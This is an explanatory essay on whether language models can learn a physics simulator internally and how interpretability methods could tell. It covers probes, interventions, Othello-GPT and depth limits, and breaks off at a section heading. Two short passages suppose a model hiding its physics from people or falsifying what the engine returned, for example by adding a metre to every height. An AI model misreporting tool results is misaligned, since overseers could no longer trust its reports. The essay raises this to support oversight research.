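# Can language models learn a physics simulator internally, and what would that mean for interpretability?

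## The question and the background it needs

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that stores the state of a physical scene and applies fixed, hand-written rules to compute the state a moment later. A neural network can also learn to predict how things move, and predict it well, from examples alone. It may do this with a computation similar to the simulator's, or in some other way. Finding out which is a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks compute.

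Ignoring air resistance, a ball dropped from a 30-metre tower falls $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, or about 19.6 metres, in two seconds. It is then about 10.4 metres above the ground. A language model can arrive at that height in two quite different ways.

One is an external simulator call. The model writes a description of the scene (a ball, its mass and height, gravity, a floor), a separate engine runs the scene for two simulated seconds, and the model receives the result as text. In *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022), one language model turns a question about two falling baseballs into a scene file, the engine MuJoCo runs it, and the outcome goes into the prompt of a second language model. The benchmark in *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues) uses the same engine but requires more interaction, because the model has to apply forces, query the state of objects, advance time and change the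 scene before it answers. Agents can now write fairly elaborate scenes too. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes an agent that turns a video of a robot's workspace into a MuJoCo scene with joints and collision shapes.

The other way is for the network to answer without an engine. Any physics it uses is then in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. A network trained as one piece from input to output, with no hand-written component for physics, is called an end-to-end model. Someone who sees only the answer "10.4 metres" can't tell whether an engine was used.

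The question took shape in 2022, in an online discussion among readers of *Mind's Eye*. One reader asked how well a model could learn to reimplement a physics simulator if it had access to the simulator during training, instead of learning to write the files that run the simulator when a question arrives. A related question was whether calling the simulator is much more efficient than relearning it. "Access" could mean that the model sees only the simulator's final answers, that it can query the simulator as it learns, or that it sees every intermediate quantity. *Sim2Reason* uses the most limited kind of access. A simulator runs random scenes, a program turns the outcomes into questions and answers, and a language model trains on those.

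The participants cared about the answer because it affects what a person can check. When a model calls MuJoCo, anyone can look at the data it sent and see which objects it described and what masses it gave them. In an end-to-end model, any part of the learned physics may connect to any other part of the network, so it is hard to tell where the physics is or what quantities the network uses to represent it. Matching a network's internal quantities to the ones people use is called the problem of ontology identification. One participant described the worry in terms of honesty. Suppose a system reports that it predicts object X will be at position Y at time T. Unless a person can read the system's physics, they can't compare the report with the simulation behind it and have to take it on trust.

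The same worry also arises in more ordinary engineering. *Physical AI* points out that when a hand-written engine gets something wrong, engineers can usually find the cause, such as a bad parameter or an effect nobody modelled. A learned model's mistakes can't be traced to one place in this way, because all of its weights may contribute to them.

If calling an engine takes far fewer resources than relearning it, developers have their own reason to keep the physics in a program that people can read. Participants in the discussion didn't settle whether developers would do so. One expected production systems to keep hand-written physics for as long as it performed more consistently in tests. Another pointed out that networks trained end to end have tended to overtake hand-crafted designs in machine learning.

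### One time step of a physics engine

An engine works on a state, the set of quantities that, together with the rules, fixes what happens next. In symbols,

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is any outside action such as a motor command, and $F$ is the transition rule. For the ball the state is a height $q$ and a velocity $v$. Height alone is not enough: a ball 20 metres up may be falling, or someone may have just thrown it upward, and the two will be in different places a tenth of a second later. In a scene with many jointed bodies the state is a longer list of the same kind. The manual chapter MuJoCo's *Simulation* gives positions and velocities as its core and adds a few extras, such as the activation of simulated muscles.

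The engine then advances the state by a small time step $h$. A companion chapter, MuJoCo's *Computation*, divides one step into 26 stages, most of which do nothing interesting for a single ball. The ones that matter here are these:

1. From the stored positions, the engine computes where every body is in space.
2. It checks which bodies touch and makes a list of contacts. For a ball in mid-air the list is empty.
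3. It adds up the forces and solves for the acceleration. The general equation is $M\dot v + c = \tau + J^\top f$, where $M$ holds the masses and inertias, $c$ collects gravity and the effects of rotation, $\tau$ collects springs, drag and motors, $f$ holds the forces at contacts and other constraints, and $J^\top$ converts those forces into the coordinates of the joints. For a ball that moves only up and down this reduces to $ma = -mg + f$. In the air $f = 0$, so $a = -g$.
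4. It updates the state: $v_{t+h} = v_t + h a_t$, and then $q_{t+h} = q_t + h v_{t+h}$.

The position update uses the new velocity, a scheme called semi-implicit Euler that is standard in physics simulation (MuJoCo also offers several more refined ones). With $h = 0.01$ seconds, the engine repeats the step 200 times to cover two seconds, and the ball falls 19.72 metres, compared with an exact figure of 19.62. Halving the time step roughly halves the error. An engine is therefore an approximation even in a textbook case, and a network that matched it perfectly would reproduce its ten-centimetre error.

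For the tall tower, $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ gives the exact answer in one line, but if the tower is only 10 metres high, the formula puts the ball 9.6 metres under the ground. In the engine, the list of contacts stops being empty after about 1.43 seconds, $f$ becomes positive, and the ball slows, stops and perhaps bounces, depending on how stiff and springy the scene file makes the contact. The same transition rule covers the tall tower, the short tower and a tower with a table at the bottom, which is a large part of what makes a simulator more useful than a collection of solved problems. This also suggests how a network might imitate a simulator without containing one. A network that had learned only the formula would do well on the tall tower and badly on the short one.

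An engine is also easy to inspect. MuJoCo stores position, velocity, acceleration and contact forces in fields with fixed names. A programmer can print the velocity at any step, or overwrite it and continue the simulation. If she saves the complete state, reloads it and steps again, she gets exactly the same next state, provided she uses the same version of the software and the same type of machine. Across versions, tiny numerical differences grow as the simulation runs, especially where bodies collide. Two versions of the same engine can therefore produce different final positions for a tumbling object, and it would be odd to hold a learned simulator to a stricter standard.

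### One pass through a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has no field with the name "velocity" in it. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries in a large model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step lets each position in the sequence draw information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

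$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + \text{attention}_i^{\ell} + \text{feedforward}_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The network computes new hidden states for each input, while the weights in the attention and feed-forward steps stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer like "10.4 metres" takes several runs.

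Training mostly consists of showing the network long sequences and adjusting its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This objective contains no term for states or transition rules. Training may still produce a network that keeps track of a state if that helps prediction, but it may instead produce something simpler that predicts the training data just as well.

Tokens needn't be words. A researcher can train a small transformer only on the heights of falling balls, recorded every tenth of a second, such as 30.00, 29.95, 29.80, 29.56. Predicting the next token then means predicting the next height (29.22), which is a physics problem that involves no language. The input doesn't include velocity, so if the network uses velocity, it has to compute it from the heights.

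In a conventional transformer, each layer has its own weights, and the number of layers is fixed before training. A physics engine applies the same rule as many times as needed. A simulator learned by a transformer therefore may not contain the loop that a programmer would write.

### Probes and interventions

How could anyone tell whether the falling-ball network uses velocity? Researchers usually start with a probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen quantity from hidden states. Say the network has eight layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. The researcher runs it on 1,000 sequences for which she knows the true velocity at the last moment, records the hidden state $h$ at the last position after layer 4, and fits

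$$\hat v = w \cdot h + b$$

on 800 of the sequences, where $w$ is a list of 128 coefficients and $b$ a constant. Then she checks $\hat v$ against the true velocity on the 200 sequences that she held back. If the two agree closely, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state gives the velocity.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe could succeed even if the network never computed the velocity. If every ball in the data starts from rest, the velocity depends only on how long the ball has been falling, and the probe may be reading the network's count of its position in the sequence. Varying the starting velocity rules out that explanation, but a second is harder to rule out. For a ball in free fall, the velocity equals the difference between the last two heights divided by the time between them, plus a constant. If the network had only copied those two heights into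 its hidden state, the probe could still recover the velocity by doing the subtraction itself.

An intervention goes a step further. The researcher changes the hidden state and watches whether the output changes as her hypothesis predicts. Suppose the ball is falling at 10 metres per second. She alters the hidden state in the direction the probe found,

$$h' = h + \frac{\Delta v}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

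with $\Delta v$ chosen so that the probe now reads 5 metres per second, and lets the remaining four layers run on the altered state. If those layers use this number as the ball's velocity, the predicted next height should come out half a metre higher than before, since the ball loses half a metre less in a tenth of a second. (Another common version copies in the hidden state from a run with a slower ball.) A shift of about the right size, over many balls and many values of $\Delta v$, is good evidence that the later layers rely on what the probe reads.

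A failure is more ambiguous. If the prediction doesn't change, the velocity may be a by-product that nothing downstream uses, or the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. If the prediction becomes nonsensical, the change may have produced a hidden state unlike any that the later layers received in training. The programmer who overwrites the velocity in MuJoCo doesn't face this ambiguity, because she knows that the field is the velocity and that the next step will use it.

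### Learned and readable are different things

Whether a network has learned a simulator is a separate question from whether anyone can read that simulator. A network might have learned one that researchers can't read, or researchers might think they have read one in a network that never learned it.

The falling-ball network might, for example, represent the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity. Energy and velocity also determine the ball's state, since its height can be calculated from them, and they are even easier to update in free fall because the energy stays constant and the velocity changes by the same amount at each step. That network would have learned a working simulator of free fall. But the height depends on the square of the velocity, so a researcher who looked for height with a linear probe might well miss it and conclude that the network doesn't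 track the ball's position.

Or the network might hold height and velocity where probes can read them, yet produce its answer from a heuristic, a rule that works on familiar cases without computing the state or the transition rule. For example, it might match the input to the nearest trajectory in its training data and repeat what came next. Its hidden states would be easy to read but contain no simulator. Both networks could give 10.4 metres for the ball on the tall tower, so we need a stricter standard than correct answers on familiar cases to decide whether a network contains a simulator.

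## What would count as a simulator inside a network

Researchers have no shared standard for what counts as a simulator inside a network. They usually ask whether the network has a "world model", a term that *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes has no precise definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network has one if it represents the current state of the world in a nontrivial way, even if it can't predict what happens next. The survey *World Models* (2026) reserves the term for a system that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. Researchers can therefore agree on all the experimental results for a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

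For a physics simulator, it helps to separate four claims, which get stronger down the list:

1. Matching outputs: for the same scene, the network's answers agree with the simulator's.
2. Readable state: a simple probe recovers the simulator's state from the network's hidden states.
3. Transition rule: the network takes that state to the next one as the simulator's rule would, including in conditions that training didn't cover.
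4. Numerical method: the network uses the same calculation as the simulator, for example the same formula for one time step.

A network contains a simulator if it has learned a transition rule that it uses to compute the next physical state from the current one. Requiring a particular numerical method would be too strict, since two physics engines can use different formulas for a time step and both be simulators. Matching outputs and a state that can be read from the network's activations are too weak as criteria, because things that nobody would call a simulator can meet them.

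### A readable state

Li and colleagues base their definition on probes. A probe, or decoder, maps the network's hidden state to a simplified description of the world, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. That description must match the one obtained by observing the world directly. The probe must come from a class of simple functions, usually linear ones, so that it can't do the computation being attributed to the network.

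They then add tests to rule out trivial successes. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input. The velocity in the falling-ball network fails this test because the last two heights in the input already determine it. The same can happen in systems that look much harder. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems with $n$ state variables. If someone records a single number from such a system over time, $2n+1$ successive readings will usually contain a distorted but complete copy of the state. A researcher who finds such a copy inside a network may only have found a property of the data. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output either. It is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output in a predictable way.

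All these tests concern the state at one moment. Li and colleagues think a testable criterion for whether a network carries out some sort of simulation would be very useful, but they leave it to future work.

### Applying the transition rule

Such a criterion can start from the same decoder. Let $h_t$ be the network's hidden state at time $t$, $D$ the decoder, $F$ the simulator's transition rule, and $N$ the computation that takes the network from $h_t$ to its hidden state one time step later. The condition is

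$$D(N(h_t)) \approx F(D(h_t)).$$

Decoding the hidden state and then applying the rule must give the same result as letting the network compute its next hidden state and decoding that. Suppose the decoder gives a ball's height as 20 metres and its velocity as −10 metres per second. The rule predicts a height of 18.95 metres and a velocity of −10.98 metres per second a tenth of a second later, so decoding the next hidden state should give roughly those numbers.

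This condition is too easy to satisfy on its own. A decoder that always returns "ball at rest on the floor" satisfies it, because a ball at rest stays at rest. So the decoder must also read the true state. But if it reads the true state at both times, the equation holds automatically, because the rule produces the true next state from the true current one. On ordinary test data, the condition therefore adds nothing to the requirement that the state be readable, and a network that looked up each trajectory in its memory could meet both.

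The condition is informative only if the researcher changes the hidden state independently of the data. She can edit $h_t$ so that it decodes to a velocity of −5 metres per second while the input still describes a ball falling at 10, and then check whether the next decoded state is the one the rule gives for the edited ball (19.45 metres and −5.98). In a transformer, later computations can use the original input and undo the change, and Li and colleagues warn that an effective intervention may have to alter several layers.

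She can also choose conditions that the training data never contained. Consider a planet, in units where the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, $GM$, equals 1. Its orbit is an ellipse with a semi-major axis (half the long diameter) of $a = 1$ and an eccentricity, which measures how stretched the ellipse is, of $e = 0.5$. At the closest point its distance from the sun is $r = a(1-e) = 0.5$, and its speed is

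$$v = \sqrt{GM\left(\frac{2}{r} - \frac{1}{a}\right)} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.732.$$

At that moment the sun loses half its mass. The planet's position and velocity stay the same, but the speed it needs to escape, $\sqrt{2GM/r}$, drops from 2 to 1.414. The planet is already moving faster than that, so by Newton's law it escapes.

A network that continues the ellipse and a network that applies Newton's law make identical predictions until the mass changes. At 3.14 time units after the change, half of the old period, the ellipse gives a distance of 1.5 units from the sun, while Newton's law gives 3.8. After a full period, the distances are 0.5 and 7.2.

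If the network's input consists only of positions, nothing at the closest point reveals the new mass, and even a perfect simulator would continue the ellipse. A fair test therefore states the masses in the input or includes a few positions from after the change. The difference between fitting the curve and using the law matters for real networks too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that predicted ordinary orbits very accurately but showed little sign of relying on Newton's law.

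### Using the same numerical method

A network that applies the right rule may still calculate the next state in one of several ways. For example, a mass on a frictionless spring with frequency 1 has acceleration $-x$. If it starts at $x=1$, $v=0$, the exact update over a time step $h$ gives $x = \cos h$ and $v = -\sin h$. A third-order Taylor step replaces these functions with the first terms of their series, giving $x = 1 - h^2/2$ and $v = -h + h^3/6$. The semi-implicit Euler step from the falling-ball example gives $v = -h$ and $x = 1 - h^2$.

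| Time step | Exact $(x, v)$ | Third-order Taylor | Semi-implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.878, −0.479) | (0.875, −0.479) | (0.750, −0.500) |
| 2 | (−0.416, −0.909) | (−1.000, −0.667) | (−3.000, −2.000) |

At a step of 0.5, the exact and Taylor positions differ by only 0.003, which a network's ordinary prediction error could easily hide. At a step of 2, they differ by almost 0.6. If a network was trained on large steps and its errors on them look like the Taylor errors, that is a clue to its method. Without that training, the errors may only mean that the network is extrapolating beyond its training data.

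Other methods always produce the same outputs as each other. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) describes a task in which $y = wx$ and the network has to predict $y$ from examples without being given $w$. If $y=6$ when $x=2$, the network can find $y$ for $x=5$ by computing $w = 6/2 = 3$ and then $3 \times 5 = 15$. It can also compute the ratio $5/2 = 2.5$ and then $2.5 \times 6 = 15$, without computing $w$. To tell which method the network uses, a researcher has to look inside it for the intermediate quantity.

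Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for concluding that a network uses a particular method. The network's hidden states should encode the method's intermediate quantity, and networks that encode it better should predict better. That quantity should account for nearly all the variation in some hidden state, and changing it in that state should change the output as the method predicts. The researchers applied these criteria to transformers trained on oscillators. The candidate methods included the exact update and the Taylor method.

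### Things that can pass for a simulator

A lookup table can match outputs perfectly. Li and colleagues mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up the move sequence in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A table for physics can't be complete because heights and velocities vary continuously, so a network using one would have to interpolate between stored cases. Its predictions might still be very accurate where those cases are close together.

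Heuristics can look nearly as convincing as a simulator. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that learned to give nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When researchers randomly blocked 1 percent of the streets, its performance collapsed. With a consistent street map, it could have found detours. A model that keeps tracing a planet's ellipse after the sun has lost half its mass fails in the same way.

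A surrogate is harder to classify. Engineers train surrogates on a simulator's runs to get approximate results much faster than the simulator can. One for the falling ball might map the starting height and velocity to the state two seconds later, skipping the engine's 200 steps. If it accepts any state, returns a full state and agrees with 200 applications of $F$, it satisfies the condition for a longer time step, and it seems fair to call it a simulator. If it returns only the final height, the output lacks the velocity needed to continue the run, and the surrogate is closer to a fitted formula.

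When a language model states Newton's second law and its textbook consequences, it may be reciting sentences it has seen many times. Zhang (2026) tried to get around this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* by inventing worlds with different laws, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the rules from everyday descriptions and then make predictions. In the most demanding world, none of the 15 runs passed. The models almost always got the direction of a change right, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. This is evidence against flexible reasoning about unfamiliar laws, but it is weaker evidence against an internal simulator, since a network with a fixed simulator of real physics might make the same errors.

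A language model may also be able to write simulator code. In that case the model produces the transition rule as text, but the computer that runs the program stores and updates the state.

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943, as Quanta Magazine recounts, that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives. In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed a specific version of this idea, an intuitive physics engine. On their account, people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a few rough simulations that allow for some uncertainty about where the blocks are. Critics such as Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus replied that people also reason well when they know too little to simulate. For example, people can tell that marbles will stay in a closed box when it is shaken,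 without knowing how many there are or where they lie.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues later found that people sometimes judge two physical events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Counting outcomes over simulated runs can't produce that answer, because every run that contains both events also contains each of them. People may well simulate some scenes and use rules of thumb for others, and a network could do the same.

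### Othello-GPT

The best-studied case of this kind is a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The state is the board and whose turn it is, and the transition rule is to place a disc and flip the trapped ones. A group including Li, Viégas and Wattenberg first trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, on sequences of random legal moves. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board, yet more than 99 percent of its predicted moves are legal.

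Researchers could read the Othello board with simple probes once they looked for the right quantities. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20 percent, while more complex probes got as low as 1.7 percent. Neel Nanda and others then used linear probes to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these exceeded 99 percent accuracy from the end of layer four. When they changed the hidden state along the directions these probes had found, the predicted moves changed too. To check for a second copy of the board, Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a probe had used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe did no better than chance.

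Othello-GPT therefore has matching outputs and a readable state that affects its predictions. But the interventions don't test the condition on the transition rule, because they test how the network gets from a board to the legal moves rather than how it gets from one board to the next.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network computes the board and found many small rules. One neuron becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. It then pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron also fires by mistake in some positions, and later layers have to correct the error. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal, and those in layers 4 to 6 identify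 about three quarters of the 1,036 relevant patterns almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues guessed that the whole algorithm is a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for compact rules and found ones that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. They then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move that pattern makes legal fell to under 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases. When a different pattern made the move legal, it fell that far in only 0.8 percent of cases. So the neurons that follow these rules do affect the output, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same prediction.

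Vafa and colleagues reached a similar view using a different test. They trained Othello networks on small new tasks in which the answer depends only on the board, and checked whether two move sequences that lead to the same board received the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer scored 0.70, about the same as one that started from random weights. When they retrained networks to output the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. This conflicts less with the probe results than it seems to, because a probe that is right on 99 percent of squares, with independent errors, would get all 64 squares right only about half the time.

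Other researchers see these small rules as the way the network builds a world model. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes many early circuits that together compute one world model and many later circuits that each use it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. Their result is evidence that the networks represent the board, but the argument about heuristics is mostly about how the networks compute it.

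One reader of Lin and colleagues' post replied that fast parallel computation tends to look like a bag of heuristics even when it implements an algorithm. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of simple logical operations, none of which resembles addition. If a short description can generate the whole list of rules in Othello-GPT, the list may be a compact algorithm laid out in parallel. Another reader explained that the network can't update the board move by move because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. By the time it has computed an earlier board, too few layers remain to use the result for the current one, so it has to work from partly finished estimates.

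Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found a mechanism that roughly fits this description. Attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This account matched what the attention layers wrote about disc colours 82 percent of the time. Maar also tested whether individual neurons each carry out one flipping rule. For a given move, he neutralised every neuron except those his rules picked out. In most layers, the network then tracked flips no better than when he neutralised all of them. He called this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons perform interpretable rules, but he had tested only one narrow set of rules and thought his code might contain a bug.

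Networks can also learn to look ahead in a game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela represents future best moves and, in certain positions, depends on these representations for its output.

The condition on the transition rule doesn't require the computation to be compact. If Othello-GPT's small rules together turned every board and move into the correct next board, including boards unlike any in training, the network would contain a simulator of Othello. None of these experiments tests that directly. The neuron for A4 gives some reason for doubt, because a network that learns a separate rule for each location needs enough examples of each one. A network trained on planetary orbits might similarly learn separate rules for different ranges of distance and mass. Together, those rules could reproduce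 every orbit in the training data and still give the wrong path when the sun's mass is halved.

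## How much size and depth a simulation needs

A network with enough capacity for a physics simulator might still learn a collection of shortcuts in training instead. One participant in the 2022 discussion of *Mind's Eye* thought capacity could matter for safety, since a model too small to contain a physics simulator can't have a hidden one.

### The argument from parameter counts

*Mind's Eye* claims that a language model with access to MuJoCo can match one about 100 times larger that has no access. The participant's argument builds on that ratio:

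1. A model with $N$ parameters that calls a simulator reasons about physics as well as a model with $100N$ parameters that doesn't.
2. So a network needs roughly $100N$ parameters to do good physics on its own.
3. The model that calls the simulator has only $N$, so it can't also contain a hidden copy of the physics.
4. All its physics is therefore in the simulator, where people can read it.

The participant added that a model with $1{,}000N$ parameters, by contrast, would have room to reimplement the simulator in a form nobody can read.

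The problem is in step 2. The ratio comes from language models answering questions, and those models learned physics from text. Most of what their parameters hold has nothing to do with physics. The size at which such a model reaches a given score depends on its training data and on the questions. Training on simulator runs, as in *Sim2Reason*, might let a smaller model reach the same score, though the simulator's size would not change. So the ratio may mostly reflect how inefficiently models learn physics from text.

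More direct estimates of a simulator's size are far smaller. The transformers that Kantamneni and colleagues trained on oscillators had one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers, and they accurately predicted the next position and velocity of springs outside the training range. A standard transformer with $L$ layers and hidden states of $H$ numbers has about $12LH^2$ weights, so the largest of these had about 61,000. A language model with 350 million parameters, a size that *Mind's Eye* tested, has room for more than 5,000 networks of that size.

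A full physics engine like MuJoCo simulates far more than one spring, but its code is compact because the same few equations apply to every object. Suppose the engine's source code took up 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, and a network could store only one bit per parameter. The code would then fit in 80 million parameters, less than a quarter of the number in that same language model. Both figures are assumptions, but the code would still fit if together they were too optimistic by a factor of four.

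To run the code as well as store it, the network would need weights that carry out the instructions and hidden states large enough to hold the scene. The scene, at least, needn't take much space. In MuJoCo, a loose rigid body has seven numbers for its position and orientation and six for its velocities, so 20 loose blocks take 260 numbers. A hidden state in a large model has several thousand.

At the very small end, a network can fail for reasons that a parameter count doesn't show. For a falling ball with heights recorded every tenth of a second, the next height is

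$$q_{t+1} = 2q_t - q_{t-1} - gh^2,$$

which for the heights 29.80 and 29.56 gives 29.22. The formula gives the latest height a weight of 2 and the one before it a weight of −1. A single attention head takes an average of its inputs in which no weight is negative, so it can't produce that combination by itself. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, found that a one-head network with attention and nothing else smooths out motion that needs weights of both signs. Adding a second head that subtracts would get around this.

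The argument from parameter counts doesn't work as stated, because a model with $N$ parameters may have ample room for a simulator. I think a weaker version is roughly right. If a model does badly on physics questions when developers take away its external simulator, it probably doesn't have a good one of its own.

That is evidence from behaviour and not from size, and it assumes that the model is trying its best on the test.

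Even a model that knows no physics could mislead people about what the engine returned. For example, it could add a metre to every height, which takes almost no parameters. The participant raised a version of this worry, that a model might run two simple problems in the simulator and then merge or invert the results. The participant doubted that a model could achieve much this way but didn't think anyone could rule it out.

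### 2,500 updates and a few dozen layers

Depth is a tighter constraint than size. MuJoCo's default time step is 0.002 seconds, so five simulated seconds take 2,500 updates, and each update needs the result of the one before. Smaller language models often have about 32 layers and larger ones about 80. If every layer carried out one update, 32 layers would cover 0.064 seconds. They would cover even less when objects touch, because MuJoCo then calculates the contact forces iteratively within each update.

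This limit applies to a single pass through the network. A network that only has to predict the next state needs one update per pass, and it can simulate five seconds by repeatedly feeding its predictions back in. A network that has to predict an object's position five seconds ahead in one pass needs a way to avoid most of the 2,500 updates.

For a ball in free fall, it can use a closed form, a formula that goes directly to the answer. The engine's updates add up to

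$$q_n = q_0 + nhv_0 - gh^2\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For the ball on the tower, this gives 19.72 metres, the same as the engine, so a network could reproduce the result of all 200 updates exactly with a few multiplications.

Other linear systems, such as masses on ideal springs, allow repeated squaring. If one update multiplies the state by a matrix $A$, then 2,500 updates multiply it by $A^{2500}$. Squaring $A$ gives $A^2$, squaring that gives $A^4$, and eleven squarings reach $A^{2048}$. Since $2500 = 2048 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 4$, multiplying the matching powers gives $A^{2500}$. Most of those multiplications can happen alongside the squarings, so the whole calculation takes 12 rounds. Simulating ten seconds would take 13 rounds. For a single spring the matrix has only four entries, and a few dozen layers could plausibly carry out 12 rounds.

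A network could also learn a larger time step. To cover five seconds in 32 layers, each layer would have to advance the scene by 0.16 seconds, or about 78 of MuJoCo's steps. That is easy in free flight. But a ball moving at 10 metres per second travels more than a metre and a half in that time. It could hit a table and bounce off within one step, and the learned rule would have to account for the bounce.

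Finally, a model can write intermediate states out as text and read them back, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, but writing states out helps only if the model uses what it writes. At ten tokens per state, writing all 2,500 states would take 25,000 tokens, while writing one for every tenth of a second of simulated time would take only 500.

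A looped transformer gets a similar benefit without writing anything, because it runs the same layers repeatedly on its hidden states. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that such a network can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. The intermediate states never appear as text, so they are harder to check.

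### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If the number of layers is fixed and the bit length of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Making the transformer wider doesn't lift this limit as long as its size stays polynomial in the input length.

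The result applies only to exact answers from a model that doesn't read its own output, on inputs that keep getting longer while the network stays equally deep. It therefore doesn't rule out solving short problems. Also, no one has proved that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ leaves out any problem that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists this as an open question, although most specialists expect that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does leave some out.

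Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that there is no general shortcut for predicting the motion of many interacting bodies. They rely on Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli's design for a computer made of billiard balls. A ball at a certain place stands for a 1 and its absence for a 0, and collisions between balls act as logic gates. Someone could lay out the balls so that their final positions give the result of any chosen computation. A shortcut that worked for every arrangement of balls would therefore be a shortcut for every computation, and few computer scientists believe that one exists.

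This is an argument about the worst case, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge. Most scenes people ask about aren't billiard-ball computers, and an approximate answer is often good enough. If the usual conjectures hold, no fixed-depth network can perfectly simulate all scenes in a single pass, but we can't conclude much from that about a simple scene such as a ball and a table.

Many video generators use diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up over many rounds. The same paper shows that if the network inside a diffusion model is limited to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the extra rounds don't take the model beyond $\mathsf{TC}^0$, provided that the model is well trained and the complexity of its output doesn't grow. A thousand rounds of cleaning up therefore can't stand in for a thousand physics updates, even though the rounds run one after another. A video model can still step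 a scene forward with little compute if it keeps track of the full state. If it loses track of a ball behind a wall, it has to reconstruct everything that happened to the ball since it was last visible.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that networks can solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links joins two points, even if their number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A physics engine solves this problem to find which blocks in a pile push on each other, directly or through other blocks. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Increasing width instead of depth would require width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

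Written steps further increase what a transformer can compute, if there are enough of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length leaves a transformer within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. With a polynomial number of steps and an idealised form of attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. An engine that runs for a reasonable number of steps runs in polynomial time, so some transformer of this kind can carry out its whole computation in writing.

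Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that extra steps never stop helping. For an input of length $n$, some problems need more than $n$ steps but no more than about $n^{1.01}$, and the same pattern holds for larger step counts. However, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much compute in practice.

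### Programs compiled into weights

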